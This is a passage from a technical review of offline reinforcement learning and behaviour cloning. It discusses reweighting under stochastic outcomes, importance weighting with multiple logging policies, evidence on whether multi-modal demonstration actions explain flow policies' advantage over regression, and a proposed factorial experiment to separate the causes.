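Returns measure the quality of behaviour reliably only if the environment is predictable. Hong and colleagues give an example with a single decision. One action always gives a reward of 0.6. The other gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, so it averages 0.5. If we keep only the runs with a return above 0.8, the only runs left are those where the second action gave 1. A policy that copies these runs will average 0.5 rather than 1, which is less than the first action gives.

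Exponential weights have the same problem. If the log contains both actions equally often, the gamble gets 96% of the weight at α = 0.1. A critic trained with uniform sampling would estimate 0.5 for the gamble and 0.6 for the other action, which ranks them correctly. But Hong and colleagues' weights also determine the critic's training data, so it would consist almost entirely of winning gambles, and the critic would value the gamble at nearly 1. Subtracting the starting state's expected return doesn't help, because the gamble's outcome is decided after that state.

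The theory behind reweighting assumes that the environment responds deterministically. Reweighted CQL still beat CQL with uniform sampling on three simple control tasks in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10% of the time. Such randomness probably averages out over a long episode. It is more dangerous when one chance event decides the outcome, as when a patient recovers despite a poor treatment.

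### When the log records which policy acted

Some logs record the source of each action. For example, a company that uses software to choose adverts can record which version made each choice and the probability that version assigned to it.

Separating the data by source makes the behaviour policy much easier to model. One can fit a separate Gaussian to each version's actions and train a classifier to predict from the state which version is acting. The classifier's probabilities are the weights in the mixture formula for β. In the two-policy example, this would give the exact result without having to infer the clusters from the data. However, the source doesn't measure quality, since one version may be better for some users and worse for others.

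Recorded probabilities also help an offline user, who can't test a policy or a choice of settings in the environment. Importance weighting estimates a new policy's average reward from the old data by multiplying each logged reward by π(a|s), the new policy's probability of the logged action, and dividing by the probability of that action when the data were collected. With several sources, that divisor can be calculated in two ways, and *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu et al., 2017) shows that the choice matters.

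In a slightly simplified version of their example, each user has a good advert worth 10 and a bad one worth 1. Version 1 shows the good advert 20% of the time and version 2 shows it 90% of the time. The new policy would show it 80% of the time, so its true value is 8.2. The log contains one decision from each version.

If we divide by the probability under the version that showed the advert, a good advert counts as 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40 from version 1 but 10 × 0.8/0.9 = 8.9 from version 2. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether version 1 happened to show the good advert. If we instead divide by the mixture probability, (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55, a good advert counts as 14.5 whichever version showed it. Both estimates are correct on average, but the second has much lower variance.

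| Method | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Divide by the acting version's probability | 64.27 |
| Divide by the mixture probability | 12.43 |
| Use version 2's data only | 4.27 |
| Weight each version's data by its reliability | 4.19 |

Agarwal and colleagues prove that dividing by the mixture probability never gives a higher variance than dividing by each version's own probability, provided every version could have taken any action the new policy might take. The mixture has a further advantage when that condition fails, because only one of the versions needs to have tried the action. Suppose version 1 always shows advert X, version 2 always shows advert Y, and the new policy would always show Y, which is worth 10. With equal amounts of data, dividing by each version's own probability gives 0 for version 1's data and 10 for version 2's, an average of 5. The mixture gives Y a probability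 of one half, so each showing of Y counts as 20 and the average over all the data is 10, the correct value.

The table also shows that data from a very different policy can make an estimate worse, even when the estimate uses the mixture probability. The last method keeps these data but weights each version in inverse proportion to the variance of its estimates. The weights are 0.02 for version 1 and 0.98 for version 2. In practice, one has to estimate those variances from the log. In experiments with classification data, this method did better than the mixture when the two logging policies were very different, but worse when they were similar.

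These results apply to single decisions. Over a sequence, the weights multiply, so ten steps with a weight of 4 each give one trajectory a weight of about a million. Since one policy usually produces a whole trajectory, the mixture's probability for a sequence of actions should be the average of each policy's probability for the whole sequence, not the product of the per-step averages.

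## How much of the difficulty in practice comes from multi-modal actions?

A single Gaussian fails when the logged actions at one state form two distant clusters, but it is less clear how often real logs contain such states. The most direct evidence comes from robot imitation, where several teams have compared policies that can represent separate clusters with policies that can't.

### Regression and flow on the same networks

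*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested the common belief that flow and diffusion policies do well in robotics because they capture multi-modal demonstrations. It compared flow policies with regression policies, which output one action per state and are trained with squared error, on 28 behaviour-cloning benchmarks. The inputs included joint positions, camera images, point clouds and written instructions.

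They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured flow by giving it a better network. They therefore used the same networks for flow and regression, and gave the regression version zeros in place of the noise and the noise level. They tried three architectures on single tasks, and fine-tuned π₀, a large pretrained robot model, on the 130 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark.

When each method used its best architecture, flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. These tasks need high precision, such as Tool-Hang, which involves a tight insertion. Push-T, a standard example of a multi-modal task, showed no substantial gap. Architecture often mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

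Pan and colleagues then sampled many actions from the flow policies at states chosen to be ambiguous, such as one in Push-T where going left or right around the block is equally good. In every case the actions formed a single cluster. This doesn't show that the data had only one mode, because diffusion policies can settle on one direction in Push-T even when the demonstrations are perfectly balanced.

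They also replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If a policy's actions formed two distant clusters at important states, the mean would fall between them and success would drop sharply. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | One random sample | Mean of 64 samples | Zero noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Push-T | 97% | 95% | 97% |

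Averaging cost at most four points. Whether or not the demonstrations had several modes, these policies did well without representing them.

In a further test, a flow policy that always started from zero noise recorded a new dataset, so that the same state always led to the same action. Flow still beat regression on the new data, by 0.72 to 0.64, compared with 0.78 to 0.58 on the original human demonstrations. Pan and colleagues rightly conclude that multi-modality can't explain the whole gap, but the gap did shrink by 60%. That reduction could be due partly to removing separate clusters of actions and partly to removing ordinary human inconsistency, such as pauses of different lengths before an insertion. The new data also cover different states, which could have affected the gap.

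### Why conflicting actions may be rare

Pan and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations are too sparse to conflict. The Kitchen task has 30 state variables, and splitting the range of each in half gives 2^30 cells, or about a billion. The version that Datres and colleagues used has 566 demonstrations. Two demonstrators who disagree will rarely do so at nearly the same state, so a regression network can learn to act one way from one starting position and another way from a slightly different one.

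The Kitchen results fit this account. The demonstrators completed the jobs in various orders, and over 1,000 runs the regression policy varied the order about as much as the flow policy did. Since a regression policy is deterministic, this variety must have come from differences in the states.

A network that switches like this has to be very sensitive to the state, and one might expect a flow to be better at it because it computes in several steps. Pan and colleagues prove a limit on this advantage for one-peaked (strictly, log-concave) action distributions. If L bounds the velocity network's sensitivity to the state, the whole flow's sensitivity is at most

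L√(1 + 1/κ),

where κ measures how concentrated the actions are. For a Gaussian, κ is one over the variance, so with a standard deviation of 0.1 the square root is only 1.005. In their measurements on Push-T, Kitchen and Tool-Hang, the regression policies were in fact the more sensitive ones.

The sparsity argument is weaker for the mixed logs used in offline reinforcement learning. Hopper has 11 state variables, and splitting each in two gives 2,048 cells. Its medium-expert dataset has two million steps, an average of nearly 1,000 per cell. This count is crude because the robot visits only a small part of the state space, but it suggests that conflicts are more plausible there than in a few hundred demonstrations of a complicated task.

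### A two-step policy that does not model a distribution

If clusters don't explain flow's advantage on precise tasks, something else must. Pan and colleagues separate three ingredients of a flow policy: it fits a distribution of actions, it sees noise during training, and it computes its output in several steps with a training target for each. They then built a "minimal iterative policy" (MIP) that drops the first ingredient. Its training loss is

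E‖π(s, 0, 0) − a‖² + E‖π(s, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²,

where z is Gaussian noise and the last input tells the network which step it is on. To act, the policy works in two steps:

1. It predicts an action a₀ = π(s, 0, 0), as ordinary regression does.
2. It feeds 0.9a₀ back in and outputs π(s, 0.9a₀, 0.9).

In the two-policy example, where A steers near −0.8 and B near +0.8, an ideally trained MIP would fail. In step 1 it would predict the mean, 0. An input of 0 in step 2 favours neither side, so the MIP would output 0 again and steer straight ahead.

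Yet MIP roughly matched flow across the benchmarks, including the precise tasks. On the longest LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. A policy that averages two equally common clusters would be unlikely to do this well if the tasks required separating them. Using noise without the second step only matched regression, and using two steps without noise did worse.

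Pan and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call manifold adherence. Flow, MIP and regression had similar errors on held-out expert data, so that error couldn't explain the differences in success. They therefore disturbed the expert trajectories slightly and measured how much of each policy's action lay outside the directions spanned by expert actions at neighbouring states. That part was smaller for flow and MIP than for regression. They conjecture that errors in those directions do the most harm in precise tasks, but say they don't know why flow and MIP make fewer of them. This makes their case against multi-modality stronger than their case for manifold adherence.

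### Counting the modes in demonstration data

Datres and colleagues examined the demonstrations themselves. Their diagnostic estimates how many clusters of actions a dataset contains at each state:

1. It collects nearby states from other demonstrations, taking at most one from each.
2. It compresses the actions that followed each of those states into two numbers and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the states and compressed actions together.
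3. It uses this mixture to calculate the distribution of actions at the original state. This prevents actions that merely change smoothly with the state from looking like separate clusters.
4. It draws 4,096 samples from that distribution, moves each one uphill to the nearest peak, and counts the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples.

On four artificial navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes, the average cluster counts were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. The next table gives the averages for robot datasets. The count can depend on how many future actions are included, so the diagnostic is run on either the next 10 or the next 30.

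| Dataset | Next 10 actions | Next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 |

The first five are standard simulated benchmarks, and their averages are close to 1. But a low average can still include important states with more than one cluster. If no state in Kitchen had more than two clusters, an average of 1.23 would mean that 23% of states had two. A robot may face a real choice at only a few points in an episode, and a bad action at one of them can determine the outcome.

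The diagnostic can also miss clusters. Its 2.5% cutoff would exclude an expert who supplied 1% of the actions, and it would merge clusters that differ only in the discarded action components. Datres and colleagues did not apply the diagnostic to D4RL's medium-expert or medium-replay data, so the low counts do not cover datasets that mix policies by design.

Their policy comparisons show that differences in scores can be a misleading measure of multi-modality. On Meta-World, where the cluster count is close to 1, success was 57.7% for regression, 34.1% for flow and 73.5% for the best latent-variable policy. These differences must have causes other than separate clusters, such as how well each model trained. On UR3 BlockPush, where a robot can push two blocks to their targets in either order, regression achieved an average of 1.99 of the two goals. Flow achieved 1.61 at its best checkpoint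 and 0.47 at the end of training.

Frequent replanning may also help regression policies. In most of these tests, the policy predicted ten actions and carried out two before predicting again. Once the robot has moved slightly to one side, its new state can indicate which route to continue. On Push-T, with policies trained to predict 30 actions, regression scored 0.75 and flow 0.81 when they replanned after every five actions, but 0.33 and 0.62 when they carried out all 30. Errors also build up over a long sequence, and the diagnostic detected hardly any clusters in Push-T's 30-action sequences, so averaging is only one possible reason for the wider gap.

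### When the alternatives are real

The tissue-grasping data in the last row come from a physical surgical robot. Datres and colleagues designed the task to have two valid solutions. The robot can grasp a piece of artificial bowel on either side of a sensitive area, which it must not touch. They recorded 45 demonstrations on each side. The policy's only inputs are the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper is open, so the initial state doesn't indicate which side to choose.

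| Policy | Successful trials out of 20 | Trials that hit the sensitive area |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 |
| Flow in action space | 19 | 1 |
| VAE with a learned prior | 17 | 2 |
| Latent-variable model that kept one side | 17 | 2 |

Regression aimed between the two grasps every time. With 20 trials each, the other three methods differ too little to rank, but all three clearly did better than regression. Regression also never succeeded on any of the four artificial navigation tasks. Averaging therefore fails badly when the same state has two common solutions and an action between them is harmful.

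If such states are rare, a policy might need randomness only there. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, designed a flow policy on this principle. It starts from

(1 − w) × recent actions + w × Gaussian noise,

where a small network chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for each action component. At w = 0 the policy continues from its recent actions without any randomness, and at w = 1 it is an ordinary flow policy.

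Without a penalty, training would push w towards 0, because recent actions are usually closer to the next actions than noise is. MARS therefore penalises starting points that vary less than the next actions do. To measure how much the next actions vary, it finds other steps with similar recent actions for each logged step and compares the actions that followed. The number of flow steps also rises with w, so the policy runs faster where it needs little noise.

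In a navigation task with four routes, w was high near the junctions and low in the narrow passages. On four physical tasks, such as picking up a cup by its rim or its handle, Jia and colleagues report a 16.67% improvement in average success over ordinary flow. The time per decision fell from about 28 to 5 milliseconds. A deterministic policy that also started from recent actions took about 3 milliseconds but always chose the same mode. Two of the physical tasks had only ten trials per policy, so each trial changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

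MARS measures spread by the average distance between actions. This distance is large both for two narrow clusters and for a single wide one, so MARS doesn't detect clusters. On two simulated tasks with only one strategy, it still learned faster than the deterministic policy. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise absorbing small variations between demonstrations. As with MIP, noise in training can help for reasons unrelated to separate clusters.

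### What changes when there is a critic

These studies all concern imitation without rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, a critic can move the actor towards one cluster of actions or, if it overrates the actions between clusters, towards those instead. Similar performance by two imitating actors is also weak evidence about behaviour models, which need to represent every supported cluster.

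Sparse data could cause a different error in a behaviour model. If the network's output can change sharply between neighbouring states, a Gaussian may fit a narrow peak around the action logged at each state. It would then place little probability in the gap between clusters, but the other cluster would wrongly appear unsupported.

Yang and colleagues changed only the type of actor in their comparison, which does include a critic. The averages below group their D4RL results by how the data was generated.

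| Datasets | Flexible actor | Gaussian actor |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, one policy (3 datasets) | 59.9 | 58.3 |
| Locomotion, several policies (6) | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Maze2D (3) | 50.9 | 9.7 |
| Simulated hand (4) | 79.7 | 61.8 |

The gap is slightly smaller in the second row than in the first, but it should be larger if mixing policies made a Gaussian actor inadequate on locomotion. As Yang and colleagues point out, single-peaked SAC policies collected these data, and any extra peaks created by mixing the policies seem to have done little harm.

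The large gaps between the flexible actor and the Gaussian occur on datasets that don't mix several trained policies. One scripted controller with changing goals produced the Maze2D data. Most of the gap on the hand tasks comes from a door-opening dataset collected by a single expert policy, where the flexible actor scored 103.0 and the Gaussian 38.9. Several behaviour policies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a flexible actor to help.

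This comparison also has limits, because a plain maximum-likelihood Gaussian could do worse on the same logs. Both actors were trained with a GAN, which can make a Gaussian drop clusters of actions instead of averaging them. At test time, the method also draws ten actions and takes the one with the highest critic value, which may compensate for a Gaussian's poor mean.

### Other reasons for a low score

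A low score on mixed data can have several causes that would remain even if every state had one cluster of actions:

- The average quality may be poor, so a constraint that keeps the actor close to the log also keeps it close to bad behaviour.
- Coverage may be uneven. A log can contain many expert steps but very few from the states where episodes begin.
- The critic may overrate untried actions. This happens even with data from a single expert.
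- The constraint may have the wrong strength. With TD3+BC, changing one fixed weight for each dataset raised the average D4RL score by almost 15 points.
- The actor may generalise badly to states outside the log. Pan and colleagues' policies differed in success despite similar errors on held-out expert data.

Most published experiments change several of these factors at once. When Cai and colleagues added random data to Walker2d's expert data, the scores collapsed, but the new data changed the average quality, the coverage and the distribution of actions. The four-goal robot tests contain clear clusters by design, but have no matching version with a single cluster. Park and colleagues showed that how an actor uses a fixed critic can greatly change its score, but they did not vary the number of clusters. Large differences between states in the spread of actions are a less likely cause of difficulty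 on D4RL's locomotion tasks, which Singh and colleagues describe as not heteroskedastic.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The two-policy example could serve as the basis for a factorial experiment, which changes each possible cause independently and tests every combination. A simulated car passes a series of junctions, and at each one policies A and B steer with a standard deviation of 0.1 around different means. An action within 0.3 of either mean earns a reward of 10, and any other action earns −10. The car then continues to the same next junction regardless of the action.

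The main factor is the distance between the two means. Changing this distance barely changes the quality of the log, because at least 99.7% of the logged actions earn 10 at any distance. It also doesn't change the coverage of states, because steering doesn't affect where the car goes next. The table shows how well a single Gaussian cloned from equal amounts of A's and B's data would perform.

| Distance between the means | Peaks in the log | Cloned actions that earn 10 |
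|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.7% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 72% |
| 1.6 | 2 | 36% |

At a distance of 0.4 there are two peaks, but the middle is still safe, so this row separates the effect of having two peaks from the effect of a harmful gap between them.

The other factors would cover the rival causes:

- Quality: the car also chooses how hard to brake, and the logged braking is centred either close to the best value or far from it. This changes the quality of the data without moving the steering clusters.
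- Coverage: the log has either equal numbers of steps at every junction or ten times fewer at half of them.
- Critic: the algorithm uses either a learned critic or the exact values, which are easy to calculate in such a small environment.
- Behaviour model: the algorithm uses either a single Gaussian or a model that can represent both clusters.

Four distances and two settings for each of the other factors give 64 combinations. Trying five constraint strengths on each combination would prevent a badly tuned constraint from looking like a modelling failure. Ten training runs at each strength for each combination would make 3,200 in all, about a fifth of the number in Park and colleagues' study. Testing each policy at junctions left out of the log, as well as at logged ones, would measure generalisation.

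The effect of the clusters is then a difference between two differences:

[flexible − Gaussian, at a distance of 1.6] − [flexible − Gaussian, at a distance of 0].

Subtracting the second bracket removes any advantage the flexible model has for other reasons, such as easier training. The same calculation on Pan and colleagues' results for human and deterministic experts gives 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12, but those two datasets differ in more than the number of clusters.

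If the difference persists with the exact critic, the cause is the behaviour model or the actor. If it disappears, the cause is that the learned critic overestimates the value of actions in the gap. If both models score badly even at a distance of 0, the cause is something other than clusters.

Another control would compare two versions of the log with identical actions, rewards and next states. Each state gets an extra input of −1 or +1, which records which policy chose the action in one version and is set by a coin toss in the other. The action's cluster can be predicted from the state only in the first version. If a Gaussian does well with the informative input and badly with the coin toss, it must be failing because of the conflict between A and B.

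The experiment would measure how much harm separate clusters can do, but not how often they occur. Running Datres and colleagues' diagnostic on D4RL's medium-expert and medium-replay logs, with a lower cutoff for rare clusters, would help measure their frequency.
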